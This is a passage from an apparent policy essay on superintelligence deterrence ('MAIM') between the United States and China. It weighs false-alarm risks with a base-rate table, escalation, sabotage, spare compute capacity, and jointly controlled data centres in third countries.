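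Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, though this is weak evidence because potential attackers may have had other reasons to hold back. The reference case's limit on training runs would be a much clearer threshold than the generals' warning, because a run above a certain size is either declared or not.

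A mistaken attack is the greater danger. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives an example in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival is running a dangerous project in 1% of months, and analysts notice it 90% of the time. The table shows what happens over 1,000 months if they also raise a false alarm in 10% or 1% of the other months.

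| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |

If a government thinks losing the race would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of an attack, it will attack whenever the danger seems more than 5% likely. It would then act on every alarm in both rows, but with the better intelligence it would make 89 fewer mistaken attacks. Verification data can therefore prevent some attacks as well as assist others. The benefit depends on both governments believing the data.

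Arnold also describes how two governments' fear of each other could escalate. Each expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. Better data about the chips would reduce only some of this fear, because important progress can come from new algorithms, which no register would show. Arnold notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with its R1 model in January 2025.

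### Escalation and unequal risks

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither country being able to win by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first the normal response to danger. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easier to disrupt, because they depend on a few enormous data centres, poorly protected laboratories and fragile supply chains. A treaty that consolidated chips would bring the world closer to what they describe.

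Better cybersecurity could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would risk nuclear war. So states might have to choose between protecting their models from theft and leaving rivals a less violent means of sabotage.

The attack might also achieve little. According to Abecassis, even the famous Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. He says that in the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, but both continue more slowly. These games are a small sample and can't show what real governments would do. If they are roughly right, though, a state determined to build superintelligence would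 accept the delay from sabotage and continue.

The countries would not be equally vulnerable. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. But China has fewer advanced chips and would struggle more to replace them. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they could neither disrupt a rival's project nor steal its models. These countries have little AI development of their own to lose, so a threat of equal sabotage in return would not restrain them.

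Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair reply to concerns about false alarms and poor intelligence, because governments could misread each other under any policy. It is less convincing about pre-emption, because officials who had publicly promised to attack at a certain point would find it harder to wait for better evidence.

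Whether anyone should attack at all depends on how decisive superintelligence would be. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a trailing country could steal models to keep up, and could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country takes control. But Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology, even if they are wrong.

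### Spare capacity

Spare capacity could reduce the value of an attack without hiding anything. Suppose an attack destroys a cluster 90 days into a 100-day training run. If the laboratory has no other copy of the half-trained model, it loses 90 days' work. If it has a copy one day old and another cluster half the size, it can finish the remaining 11 days' work in 22 days. Knowing when to strike would then be much less useful to the attacker.

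In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour this kind of resilience as a way to deter conflict over AI. They would not try to slow AI development. Mazarr recommends backup capacity too, along with air defences, hardened buildings and hiding or dispersing parts of the AI industry. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's programme. If China followed the same advice, each country would be hiding the parts of its AI industry that the other most wanted to see.

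Registered backups avoid that conflict. Inspectors could count the spare chips and check that they were idle or doing permitted work, and the records could show where copies of a half-trained model were. Undeclared backups would protect against an attack just as well, but a project could also use them to continue a forbidden run in secret. For supporters of MAIM, even a registered backup is a drawback, because a project that can recover in three weeks is harder to deter.

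### Chips on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues also consider moving some of each country's chips to a jointly controlled data centre in a third country. They discuss it mainly as a place to check records, but think it could also be used to train and run models. A state that left the agreement would lose access to its chips there, which would give it a reason to stay. The two countries could begin by moving a small share of their chips and increase it at the same pace as each other as they gained confidence.

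If both governments kept valuable hardware in the same building, neither could bomb it without destroying its own chips. That would protect the shared centre but not each government's sites at home. Each government might also want the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone tried to seize them, and that would let one government disable the centre without firing a missile.

The host country also matters. Harack and colleagues think that a small centre used only for checking would give its host little power, especially if there were several such centres in different countries. Brookings is more worried about American companies moving large amounts of AI development abroad, where a host could demand data under its laws or use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute. These judgements are compatible, because losing a checking centre would interrupt verification, while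 losing a large training centre could set back a country's whole AI programme.

Putting a data centre in a third country doesn't guarantee its safety either, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. A large neutral centre would also be an attractive target for any country outside the agreement, because one attack could damage both American and Chinese AI without destroying any of the attacker's own chips.
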